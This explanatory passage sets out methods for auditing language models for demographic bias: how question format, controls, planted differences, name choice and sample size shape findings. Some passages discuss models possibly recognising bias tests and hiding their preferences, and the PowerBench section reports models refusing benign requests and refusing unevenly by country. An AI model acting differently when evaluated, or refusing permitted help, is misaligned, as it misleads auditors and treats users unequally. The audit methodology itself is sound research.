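The model passes two of these audits and gets the worst possible result in two others, although its underlying preference is the same in all six. A yes-or-no question hides a difference unless the model's threshold falls between the two candidates. A coarse scale can hide it too, since both candidates would probably get a 4 out of 5. If the model consistently favors one candidate even slightly, a forced choice makes it pick that candidate every time. Real models are noisier, so their results are usually less extreme.

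### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Audits of the same models have found bias in opposite directions. In one case, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women's names when choosing among job candidates, but gave women lower salaries when setting pay for one candidate at a time. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites this case and tests whether the form of the question could explain such contradictions.

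Lukk wrote 75 short requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, using real GoFundMe campaigns as a guide, and attributed them to 40 names that signalled race and gender. Fourteen models then did three tasks. In the rating task, the model gave a single request a priority from 1 to 5. In the ranking task, it put two, four or five requests in order. In the allocation task, it divided $10,000 among them.

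When rating, the models favoured minority claimants over White ones, by 0.09 points for Black claimants (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14), 0.06 for Hispanic claimants and 0.05 for Asian claimants. When ranking, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below White ones (0.017 to 0.116). They placed Hispanic claimants 0.044 positions below White ones, with an interval that just includes zero, and there was no detectable difference between Black and White claimants. Asian claimants are the only group with clear evidence of an advantage in one task and a penalty in the other.

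These effects are small. A difference of 0.09 amounts to one extra point for every eleven requests, and 0.067 to one lost place in about fifteen rankings. The models rated requests singly but ranked them in groups, so the reversal could come from comparing requests or from giving a rank instead of a rating. The reversal may not extend far beyond charity. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did not find it in hiring, lending or medical triage, though unlike Lukk, they allowed ties in the rankings.

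Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. In "transparent" prompts, the requests were identical except for the name. In "disguised" prompts, each name came with a different story, and Lukk rotated the stories so that every group had each of them equally often. When the transparent prompts varied race, the median model divided the money equally every time. With disguised prompts, it did so only 2% of the time. The average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121, and the gender gap from $25 to $102. (An equal share among four claimants is $2,500, so $121 is about 5% of it.)

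An auditor who used only the transparent prompts would have cleared nearly every model. But some of the increase in measured bias may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so chance differences add to the total instead of cancelling out, while equal splits contain no chance differences. It is unclear why the models split the money equally. They may recognise a bias test or respond to a format they met in training. Equal shares may also be the correct answer to identical requests, as Lukk grants.

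### One person at a time or two side by side

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi and colleagues isolated the effect of comparison by rewriting the same test items in two forms. In one of their toy examples, the first form is the yes-or-no question "Should the school hire Mary?" and the second is a choice between hiring Mary and hiring James. They ran each prompt 25 times on each of ten open-weight models and showed the two options in both orders.

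Their measure, the parity gap, runs from 0 for equal treatment to 1 for a complete preference, with a sign for the direction. In a forced choice, it is the share of answers for one group minus the share for the other. For separate questions, they use the shares of yes answers for the two groups, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

gap = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

One of their five main tests describes decisions that benefit the person selected. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B showed no gap when asked about men and women separately, but a gap of 0.77 in favour of women when made to choose between them, which means it chose the woman about 89% of the time. GPT-oss-120B's gap grew much less, from 0.02 to 0.10. The gap was significantly larger under comparison in 46 of the 50 combinations of model and gender test. One combination clearly showed the opposite, with GPT-oss-120B attributing toxic sentences to men even more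 consistently when asked about each gender separately.

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that separate questions give an illusion of fairness and that comparison reveals hidden prejudice. But part of the difference may be arithmetic. If a model answers yes for 90% of women and 80% of men, the formula gives a gap of 0.06. The same lean could make it choose the woman every time in a direct comparison, as with James and Mary. The larger figure may not mean a stronger prejudice, but it does describe what happens when a recruiter asks the model to pick one of two candidates.

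The difference between the forms nearly disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to determine the answer. On BBQ questions of that kind, the gap never exceeded 0.05 in either form. The form therefore matters most when nothing relevant separates the options, as in auditors' paired prompts. It may matter much less when an employer is choosing between a strong and a weak candidate.

### Forced choices and neutral options

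If a model has no consistent preference and the auditor forbids ties, an irrelevant factor such as the order of the options may decide the answer, as may have happened with the two parties in the 2023 ChatGPT study. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) had nine open-weight models compare résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The résumés differed only in a closing section on community work, activities and interests, which hinted at the candidate's ethnic background.

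When Chen and Xiao made the models choose between candidates, the models overwhelmingly picked the one shown first. In the comparison with Anglo candidates, they also selected one group 39% as often as the other (a selection-rate ratio of 0.39), a disparity that looks like severe discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

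Chen and Xiao conclude that the forced choice created the disparity. Marcuzzi and colleagues, by contrast, think that neutral options hide a real bias. They added "Prefer not to answer" to their comparisons. On the test of beneficial decisions, nine of the ten models chose it between 83% and 98% of the time, but the remaining answers often still favoured one gender.

By the paper's own figures, the neutral option moved the gap by more than five percentage points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and test, with 13 decreases and 10 increases, although the text describes such changes as rare. For Llama-3.1-70B on beneficial decisions, the gap fell from 77 points to 33. Some of the decreases may come from the scoring rule, which treats a question as perfectly balanced if the model always chose the neutral option. An auditor who offers a neutral option should therefore publish how often the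 model chose it and how the other answers were divided.

Reversing the order of the options helps to decide between the two interpretations, because averaging over both orders cancels out a preference for the first option but not a preference for a group. Marcuzzi and colleagues averaged over both orders and still found large gaps. Even when they told Llama-3.1-70B to answer at random, it chose the woman about 86% of the time. This tendency is real, but it affects people only when a user makes the model break ties.

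Chen and Xiao also reversed the order, so a preference for the first candidate shouldn't produce a ratio of 0.39 by itself. The models chose the versions for the five ethnic groups over a résumé with no closing section at similar rates, between 59% and 63%. The 0.39 may therefore reflect a small bias that the forced choice enlarged.

Models sometimes return a tie even when the instructions forbid it. In Lukk's ranking task, they did so for 6.8% of the transparent prompts that varied race, and Lukk excluded those answers as invalid. Including them changed the estimated differences by no more than 0.002 positions. Without that check, readers couldn't have known whether the exclusions affected the results.

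### Asking for written reasoning

Auditors and employers often ask a model to reason before it answers, hoping for a more careful judgement. Marcuzzi and colleagues did this in their main tests. When they asked for an immediate answer instead, Llama-3.1-70B's preference for women in forced choices fell from 0.77 to 0.24. With separate questions, reasoning made little difference on most of the tests.

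The effect is harder to judge for some other models. On one test of stereotypes, GPT-oss-120B's gap fell from 0.65 with reasoning to 0.00 without it. But the researchers allowed only five tokens (words or pieces of words) for an immediate answer, and they scored a question with no readable answer as balanced. A model that began to reason anyway and ran out of tokens before answering would therefore also score 0.00.

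Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on anonymised résumés for jobs in Singapore. The models compared résumés head to head and also scored them separately, with and without first giving a short explanation. Asking for explanations did not consistently make the outcomes fairer, and for some models and settings it increased the disparities. An employer who adds a request for explanations as a safeguard should retest the tool with that request included.

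A model's explanation may also not match its choice. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) required eight models to give both, and three model judges then decided whether each explanation endorsed the stereotype. In 31% of 7,959 answers, the choice matched the stereotype but the explanation did not endorse it. The reverse happened in 3%. An audit that scored only the choices would therefore have reported much more bias than one that scored only the explanations. Neither score is simply the correct one, because a forced choice of the stereotyped option isn't necessarily agreement with it.

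### Equivalent wordings and missing details

Even within one form, the wording can change the answer. Gan and colleagues asked the eight models about 200 statements of stereotypes, wording the question five ways, from "Do you agree with this statement?" to "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?" The verdict changed at least once for 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs.

Models sometimes change their answers when asked the same thing again, so wording does not explain every changed verdict. On a subset of 320 combinations, the verdict changed 10.5% of the time on average with three different wordings and 6.3% of the time with three identical requests. More than half of the instability would therefore have occurred without rewording. The difference of 4.25 points has a confidence interval of 0.97 to 7.47, but the interval includes zero when Gan and colleagues account for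 having tested only eight models.

Each model's overall bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings. The ranking of the models was more stable. Four wordings left it almost unchanged, and the fifth reversed the order of 14.3% of model pairs.

Changing the task had a larger effect on the ranking. Gan and colleagues put the same 200 statements into four formats modelled on existing bias tests, and 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once. GPT-5.4 chose the stereotyped answer 6.75 points less often than Llama-3 70B on questions in the style of BBQ, but 24 points more often when the task was to pick the more natural of two sentences. Each developer could truthfully call its model the less biased of the two by reporting only one of these formats.

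Auditors can reduce this problem without collecting more answers. With 200 answers per model, an audit that used a single prompt template missed the average over 360 templates by 10.63 points. When Gan and colleagues spread the 200 answers at random over all the templates and statements, the error fell to 1.86 points. (The 360 templates are their own selection, so a small error means agreement with their average and not with some true level of bias.)

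The amount of information in the prompt can also matter. In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues had six models assess 1,388 vehicle insurance claims, varying whether the prompt included the claimant's name and a description of the accident. With both included, no model treated men and women significantly differently. With the name but no description, GPT-4o awarded men $128 more than women on average. They also tested non-binary claimants and claims with no gender specified. They found nine significant differences in all, only two of them with the full prompt.

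Huang and colleagues caution that they did not test whether the gaps changed between prompts. A gap can be significant under one prompt and just short of significance under another, even if its size barely differs. Their results show that a single prompt can miss a disparity, but they do not show that adding a description removes it.

### Which form should count

An employer might argue that most of these comparisons are irrelevant and that an auditor should test the model in the form closest to real use. There is good evidence that realism matters. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports minimal gender bias in four models under a simple hiring prompt, but substantial bias in favour of women once the prompt included realistic information about the company. A claim about one particular hiring tool should therefore rest on tests in the form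 that the tool uses.

A claim about the model in general is different, because people use the model in different ways. One recruiter may ask for scores and another for the best two of ten candidates, and either may later change the prompt. A realistic question can also fail to detect bias. When Chen and Xiao asked for yes-or-no shortlisting decisions, most models advanced every candidate, so those models could not show a disparity. The same models might treat groups differently for a job with a higher bar. Forced choices are useful here as a stress test, provided the auditor labels them as one.

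Auditors can also decide which form is "closest to real use" after seeing the results, so they should disclose every form they tried and which they chose in advance, as they do with prompts. Lukk comes close to this standard. It fixed its prompts in advance and released the answers to three alternative wordings along with the main results. One of these wordings told the model to judge by need, and another by merit. On a subset of the requests, the median model's funding gap between people who had and had not caused their own hardship was $165 with the original wording, $280 with "need" and $381 with "merit". Lukk therefore warns that the dollar amounts apply only to the original wording.

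An audit's claims should cover only the form of question it tested. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B, after reasoning step by step, chose women in about 89% of forced choices on one test and showed no gap when asked about each person separately. "Llama favours women" and "Llama treats men and women equally" are both too broad, although a published number could be cited for each.

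## Baselines, control groups and planted differences

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead kept the gender and reworded one sentence in each question, the model changed 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the model may have been reacting to the edit and not to the gender. Without the second test, the first result would have looked like evidence that the model treats men and women differently.

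A control has to match the test in everything except the detail under study. In a hiring audit, that covers the résumé, the instruction, the order of the candidates, the model and its settings. It also covers less obvious things, such as the length of the prompt, the number of words that change and the calculation at the end. No single control achieves all this, because any edit to a text changes several things at once. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the words the model receives. Auditors therefore combine several comparisons:

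| Comparison | Example in a hiring audit | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No detail added | The résumé without a name | One group's loss passing for the other's gain |
| Neutral detail | An irrelevant word in place of the group label | A reaction to any added word |
| Placebo | Two sets of White men's names, compared as if they were two groups | A gap that the method produces by itself |
| Planted difference | A known penalty for one group | An audit too weak to find a bias |
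| Other models | The same prompts, sent to rival models | Blaming one developer for a bias that all models share |
| Human comparison | The same résumés, sent to recruiters | Blaming the model for a bias that people share |

### Missing details, neutral details and placebos

Tonneau and colleagues compared each answer with the answer to the same request without any hint of the user's identity. Adding the user's name changed the answers, but the changes followed almost the same pattern across requests for names suggesting Black and White users (a correlation of about 0.99). An auditor who compared only Black names with the baseline would have attributed the changes to race, even though White names caused similar ones. A baseline without identity details is useful, but an audit also needs to compare groups.

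A neutral detail is an irrelevant word or phrase put where the demographic label would go. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) added "White", "Black" or "standing" at the same place in its test items. The average score across five models, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.025 with "White" and by 0.102 with "Black", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". Adding a word therefore doesn't explain the changes by itself, although another neutral word might have had a larger effect.

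Neutral text is also useful for testing instructions. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking a model to reason changes how it treats different groups. A request to reason also makes the prompt longer, so they wrote another instruction of nearly the same length (107 characters against 101) that didn't ask for reasoning. If both instructions have the same effect, reasoning isn't the cause.

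A *placebo condition* varies only something irrelevant and shows how large a difference the method produces by itself. The simplest changes nothing. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a clinical AI assistant the same sixteen invented patients ten times each, without altering a word, and compared the runs in pairs. The assistant's decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid, differed in 8.7% of the comparisons. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If an audit of the model with the 8.7% rate found that changing the patient's race altered 9% of decisions, that number alone would not be evidence of bias.

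Repeating an identical prompt is a weak control, however, because harmless edits also change models' answers. Yang and colleagues re-examined MedPerturb, which had tested medical advice from models by changing patients' gender or style of writing in 100 case descriptions. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the answers varied more after the edit than between identical runs. When the researchers compared the same edits with paraphrases that altered an equal share of the text, 12 of the 14 no longer stood out. The share has to match because bigger edits change more answers. On one question, a model changed its answer 6% of the time when a paraphrase replaced 5% of the text, and 14% when it replaced 60%.

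Only five of the 120 statistical tests against the matched paraphrases showed a significant effect, and none of the five concerned gender. Gender may still affect the models' answers, because the sample was small and the measures ignored the direction in which answers changed, which can hide a bias. Suppose a model sends 20% of men and 30% of women to intensive care, at random and regardless of the case. A man and a woman with identical records then get different decisions 38% of the time (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3). Two runs on the same man differ 32% of the time and two on the same woman 42%, an average of 37%. Women go to intensive care 50% more often than men, yet changing the patient's gender raises the rate of changed decisions by only one percentage point.

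Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general rule for yes-or-no decisions, where δ is the true difference between the two probabilities:

rate of changed decisions = average rate between identical runs + δ²

In the example, δ is 0.10 and δ² is 0.01. An auditor should therefore also subtract one group's rate from the other's to show the full ten-point difference. Yang and colleagues measured direction in a second experiment, with biographies of professors and nurses. Changing the person to a woman rarely changed Qwen3-32B's answer, but it consistently moved the model's underlying scores away from "professor" and towards "nurse".

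The placebo also has to go through the same calculation as the test. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two identical runs, and read the ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. Their later version explains the mistake. The gap between the highest and lowest random scores tends to grow with the number of scores. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gap is 2.53 standard deviations for six scores and 1.13 for two. The ratio would therefore be about 2.25 without any bias, which accounts for nearly all of the 2.4 they found.

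### Planted differences

An audit may find no bias because its method cannot detect any. To check, an auditor can introduce a *planted difference*, a disparity of known size, and see whether the audit recovers it. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller of their two models changed its answer 87% of the time and the larger one 96%, far more often than after a paraphrase. They also asked the same question after making the patient a year older, which should not affect the answer. For the smaller model, four of five measures showed no effect, and the fifth only just reached significance.

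Detecting a difference that obvious shows that the audit works at all, but not that it can detect a subtle bias, so the planted difference should be about as large as the bias in dispute. Planting it in the prompt tests every step from the model's processing of the cue to the final calculation, whereas planting it in the recorded answers tests only the calculation. An audit could pass that second test even if the names had no effect on the models' answers.

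### Other models and human judges

If an auditor tests only one developer's models, readers may blame that developer for a bias that every model shares. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, and varied the countries of the user and the other party. On average, the twelve American and the twelve Chinese models were both more willing to help reduce the power of someone from the United States or an allied country than of someone from China or its allies. The researchers had expected the models to side with their developers' countries. An audit of the Chinese models alone could easily have presented the bias as specific to Chinese models.

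Rival models are a poor standard of fairness because they may have learned the same prejudices from similar texts. People are a poor standard too. The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment favoured applicants with White-sounding names, so a model that matched them would also be biased.

Comparing models with humans does not replace a placebo either. The original MedPerturb study reported that changes of gender and style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. That may be true, but the models may just be more sensitive than doctors to how a case is written. When Yang and colleagues added paraphrases, the effect of the gender edits on the models was indistinguishable from the effect of rewording.

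### What a name signals besides race

Most of the audits described so far use names, which can signal more than race. Morla and colleagues' White male candidates include Geoffrey Schroeder and Brad Baker, and their Black male candidates include Jamal Washington and Leroy Jefferson. When the researchers checked how the names came across, the intended race was clear almost every time, but perceived social class varied with race. Names also differ in familiarity. If Jamal Washington scores lower than Geoffrey Schroeder, the model may be responding to race, to presumed class, to how common the name is, or to all three.

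When an audit uses names to signal gender and ethnicity, a finding of no bias may only mean that the models didn't connect the names with the groups. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, checked for this by having each model infer the gender and ethnicity behind every name, and all the models answered as intended. This check doesn't show that the names signalled only gender and ethnicity. The paper notes that they may also suggest class, regional origin and time of immigration.

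The number of names also matters. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes an audit of how models judge start-up founders, using 36 names from six origins. ChatGPT generated the names, and the researchers disclose that they didn't validate how people or software perceive them. They also warn that three names per gender and origin is few. If one of the three scores three points lower for a reason specific to that name, its group's average falls by one point.

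Auditors can reduce the confusion by choosing names that suggest different classes within each race, or by leaving out one name at a time to see whether the result depends on any single name. They can also state the group outright. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports an audit that used the same patients in two conditions, one that stated race and sex and one that gave only a name. Stating the group removes the doubt about whether the model inferred it from the name, but it makes the purpose of the test more obvious.

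A clear association between names and class doesn't establish discrimination. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) gives the example of a model that links a surname with an elite university. That link alone doesn't show whether the model would favour the surname in a later decision.

### An audit with four ranking conditions

Vohra and Ravikiran used most of these controls in a single audit. They tested whether the reversal Lukk found in charity, where some groups gained in ratings but lost in rankings, also appeared in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took twelve applications per domain from *AgentFairBench*, none of which hinted at race or gender, and added 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. In all, they sent 40,726 requests to five models, two with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three without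 (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

Before collecting any answers, they fixed the primary test, which was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants changed direction between ratings and rankings. For the rankings, each model saw four applications at a time and could give them equal ranks. There were four conditions, each with 150 sets of applications per domain:

| Condition | The four applications | What varies between groups | Tied | Called a bias test (multiple choice) | Called a bias test (own words) |
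|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile, different races | Identical | Race, through the name | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same profile, different hobbies | Identical | A hobby or a neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised | Of different quality | Race, through the name | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Disguised placebo | Of different quality | Nothing relevant: the names share one race and gender, and the groups are made up | 0% | 74% | 5% |

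In the disguised condition, every racial group had strong and weak applications equally often and appeared equally often in each position. Each prompt looked like an ordinary ranking of unequal candidates, and the effect of race could be detected only across many prompts. The placebo used the same arrangement with meaningless groups, so any gap between them would be a false alarm. The paper reports the placebo's rates of ties and recognition but not the size of that gap, which readers need to judge how often the design produces false alarms.

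The models were allowed to tie applications, and they tied every set that was identical except for racial cues. In the hobby condition, they also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties therefore show neither that the models are fair on race nor that they recognised the test and hid their preferences. All of the audit's evidence on ranking comes from the disguised condition.

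To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran opened a new session, showed each model the request it had received and asked what the request was for. When the options included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", the models chose it for all of the transparent race comparisons. But they also chose it for 74% of the placebo sets, where race didn't vary, so the option itself evidently suggests the answer. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89% of the transparent race comparisons as bias tests. By these descriptions, the disguise worked almost perfectly. Both questions came after the ranking, so neither shows what influenced a model while it was ranking.

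### What the audit found and could have found

The primary test found no reversal, but it could not rule out one as large as the reversal in charity. The estimated change between formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. None of the 36 planned comparisons, which covered four groups, three domains and three forms of question, remained significant after correction.

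Some of the uncorrected results suggest that Black applicants received slightly higher ratings. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.047 points in hiring (0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 in lending (0.016 to 0.074). Vohra and Ravikiran therefore describe the hiring figure as below the threshold rather than as zero.

The planted differences show how far the null results can be trusted. In the triage rankings, a planted difference of 0.50 was measured as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Differences of 0.10 and 0.05 were measured as 0.08 and 0.03, but with intervals that included zero. The disputed ranking penalty was 0.067 positions, so the check failed at the size that mattered most. Because the differences were planted in the rankings, the check also couldn't show whether the models had registered the names. The researchers say they did not measure this.

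Vohra and Ravikiran got better evidence by adding 3,000 ranking requests in hiring after seeing the first results. They disclosed that they had decided on this late and kept the new data out of the 36 planned comparisons. The gap between Black and White applicants was now 0.008 positions, and the data excluded a gap of more than 0.052, which rules out a penalty of the published size, 0.067, in hiring. In lending and triage, the smallest gaps the audit would usually find were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so it could have missed a penalty of 0.067.

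Lukk published a penalty of 0.067 for Asian claimants. The hiring test excluded a gap of this size, but only between Black and White applicants, and the paper reports no equally precise test for Asian applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran also reran the original charity requests on their five models. Both effects were in the same direction as in Lukk's study, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may depend on something in the charity materials or on Lukk's rule against ties in the rankings.

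The order in which applications were listed had a clearer effect than any name. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the disguised rankings (0.03 to 0.18). That is 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest demographic difference (0.049). But the interval for the difference between those two figures includes zero, so the audit doesn't establish that listing order matters more than race or gender.

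### A false alarm about wording

Vohra and Ravikiran then nearly reported a bias that they had created themselves. They repeated part of the hiring audit with two reworded instructions, and the first seemed to bias the models against Black applicants, with an effect of −0.32. The interval ran from −0.42 to −0.22, well below zero.

The effect came from how the researchers had assigned the names. A fixed schedule gave each of the twelve applications only certain names, and Black names went to weaker applications. The applications that carried Black names in this part of the audit had averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original instruction, compared with 3.39 for those that carried White names. When the researchers compared both groups on the same applications, the effect shrank to −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.06). When they reran the test with the names spread evenly, it was +0.01.

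More answers on the same schedule would only have made the wrong figure look more certain. An auditor who tests a subset of the prompts has to check again that each group has equally good applications. Readers can check this themselves if the auditor publishes which name went with which application.

The audit has other limits. Names were its only signal of race and gender, and twelve applications per domain is a small set of cases, however many names an auditor puts on them. Morla and colleagues had one practitioner per field review their profiles, without telling the reviewers that the study was about fairness. The triage reviewer objected that triage sets priorities and doesn't turn patients away, which makes a yes-or-no decision on urgent care somewhat artificial. The lending reviewer rated the profiles realistic but gave them only 2.92 out of 5 for having enough information to decide.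 Any audit that reuses the profiles has the same weaknesses.

### When the control set is smaller than the test set

*PowerBench* needed a different kind of control because it studies refusal. Bias in refusal can't appear in control requests that models never refuse, so Martorell and colleagues wrote requests that shift nobody's power but that a cautious assistant might still decline, such as an excuse to cover up a lie, a violent piece of fiction or an explanation of how a scam works. Models refused 20.3% of them, close to the 23.6% for requests to take power from someone else. The control requests also match the others in setting, number of people affected and the user's standing, though they inevitably differ in subject.

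The benchmark also has a placebo test, in which the researchers swapped the user's and the other party's countries when both were neutral between the United States and China. Which country counted as the first side was arbitrary, so the measured bias should have been zero. It was −0.004, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.04.

But the control has only 192 requests, compared with 576 across the three kinds of power-shifting request. With a third as many prompts, a confidence interval is roughly 1.7 times as wide, other things being equal. A bias of the same size could therefore be statistically significant in the test set and undetectable in the control. Martorell and colleagues call this a limitation of every comparison between the two.

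As with the insurance claims in the audit by Huang and colleagues, a significant result in one set and none in the other doesn't establish a difference between them. Martorell and colleagues therefore tested the differences directly, and some were significant. The tendency to refuse less when the American side would lose power was stronger in the pooled power-shifting requests than in the control (p = 0.017). More capable models were also significantly more reluctant to help users who said they were AI agents when the request shifted power. The control showed no detectable trend of this kind, but the difference between the two trends was not significant (p = 0.094).

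Each kind of request has 192 requests, the same number as the control, so comparing one kind at a time with the control removes the imbalance in sample size. The difference between them still has to be tested directly. When Martorell and colleagues weighted the models by how much people use them, the bias against the American side was significant for requests to reduce someone's power and undetected in the control, but the difference between these two results was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

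## Sample size, uncertainty and the number of comparisons

Small biases take far more answers to detect than most people expect. Suppose a model invites 20% of the candidates in one group to an interview and 22% in another. To detect that gap reliably, an auditor needs about 6,500 answers for each group. The standard formula for comparing two proportions is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

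Here *n* is the number of answers per group, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, the share of audits of an unbiased model that would report a difference. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, so an audit finds a real gap of this size four times out of five. The terms in square brackets are the chance variation in yes-or-no answers. In the example, *n* is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) / 0.0004, or about 6,500.

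| True rates in the two groups | Gap (points) | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 10 | 290 |
| 20% and 25% | 5 | 1,090 |
| 20% and 22% | 2 | 6,500 |
| 20% and 21% | 1 | 25,600 |
| 50% and 52% | 2 | 9,800 |

Because the formula squares the gap, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers.

The formula assumes that the two groups consist of unrelated applications. Paired prompts need fewer, because both versions share a résumé and a job posting. For pairs, the formula becomes

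*n* = 7.84 × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*²

where *d* is the share of pairs with different answers and *g* is the gap. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, about 1,130 pairs are enough to detect a two-point gap. With unrelated applications and the same yes rate of roughly 90%, the auditor would need about 3,500 per group.

An auditor whose budget fixes the sample size can calculate the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that an audit of that size would usually find. With 1,000 answers per group and a rate of 20%, it is about five percentage points. Readers can also estimate it by multiplying half the width of a published 95% confidence interval by about 1.4. In the race test of GPT-5.4-mini by Gao and colleagues, half the width is 0.35 points, so the audit would usually have found a bias of half a point.

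Many papers don't report enough for readers to do even this rough check. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. According to ExecutiveGov, draft guidance on benchmark tests from NIST, the American standards agency, recommends that evaluators publish confidence intervals or standard errors and limit their claims to what they tested.

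### When an audit finds no difference

A result of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a large bias. An audit with 290 answers per group will usually fail to detect a five-point gap, so a developer could avoid finding a significant difference by collecting very little data.

An *equivalence test* presumes that there is a difference large enough to matter and requires evidence against it. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The usual version uses two one-sided tests (TOST), one for each direction. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

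For GPT-5.4-mini, that interval runs from about 0.43 points in favour of Black names to 0.15 points against them. The model therefore passes if the margin is half a point but fails if it is a quarter of a point. This result is a much better basis for calling the model nearly even-handed on this test than the lack of a significant difference.

Choosing the margin is difficult. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), which tests whether model answers can stand in for those of survey respondents, uses a margin of 0.02 in one worked example and 0.1 in another. An auditor who picks the margin after seeing the results can make almost any model pass. Expressing the margin as a number of people helps show how much a small difference can matter. With 100,000 applicants in each group, half a percentage point is 500 interviews.

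Showing equivalence also takes a lot of data. At a rate of 20% and with no true gap between groups, an auditor needs about 6,900 answers per group for an 80% chance of confirming that the gap is under two points. If the true gap is one point, the auditor needs about 20,000 per group. Auditors who can't collect that many answers can at least publish the largest bias consistent with their data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did for their hiring rankings.

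### Fifty answers to one prompt

The sample size in all these formulas is the number of independent answers. An auditor can send the same prompt to a model fifty times for a few cents, but the fifty answers are not independent, because they are all affected by the peculiarities of that prompt. If the model rates a résumé poorly once, it will probably do so every time.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

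effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the total number of answers, *m* the number of repeats per prompt and *r* the correlation between answers to the same prompt. The correlation is 0 if repeats are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if repeats of a prompt always give the same answer.

If an auditor scores 100 résumés 50 times each, and scores for the same résumé have a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 scores are equivalent to 5,000 / 25.5, or about 196, independent ones. Further repeats would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 100 / 0.5 = 200. Scoring 1,000 résumés five times each would also take 5,000 requests, but the effective sample size would be about 1,670. For a fixed number of requests, adding new prompts is nearly always better than adding repeats.

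Even a weak correlation between scores on the same item can greatly reduce the effective sample size if each item is scored many times. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's later judgements, collected 8,387 scores on 63 items, or about 133 per item. The correlation was 0.066, yet by the study's own calculation the scores were equivalent to about 870 independent ones. That was still enough to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, and the study found an effect of 0.17.

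In an audit with paired prompts, the correlation that matters is between repeated measurements of the *gap* between the two names' scores. A weak résumé lowers both scores, so its effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Gaps measured on the same résumé can still be correlated, because the model may treat the names differently on some résumés and equally on others. An auditor who uses the correlation between raw scores will usually underestimate how much information the data contain, and one who ignores correlation altogether will overestimate it.

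*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, argues that ordinary power calculations fail for this reason. It proposes finding the necessary sample size with simulations and a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much results vary between prompts and between repeats of the same prompt. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used such models for tests that included BBQ, with a separate term for every prompt, so that repeated answers to a question didn't count as new questions.

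*The Dice Roll Method* credits the recommendation to NIST. It comes from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. NIST's summary, *New Report*, is more cautious and calls mixed models "one promising approach". Mixed models require more assumptions than a simple average, and Keller and colleagues tested them on questions with right answers, not on bias.

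Keller and colleagues' most useful contribution for bias audits is the distinction between *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions of that kind that someone might have written. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. When they evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

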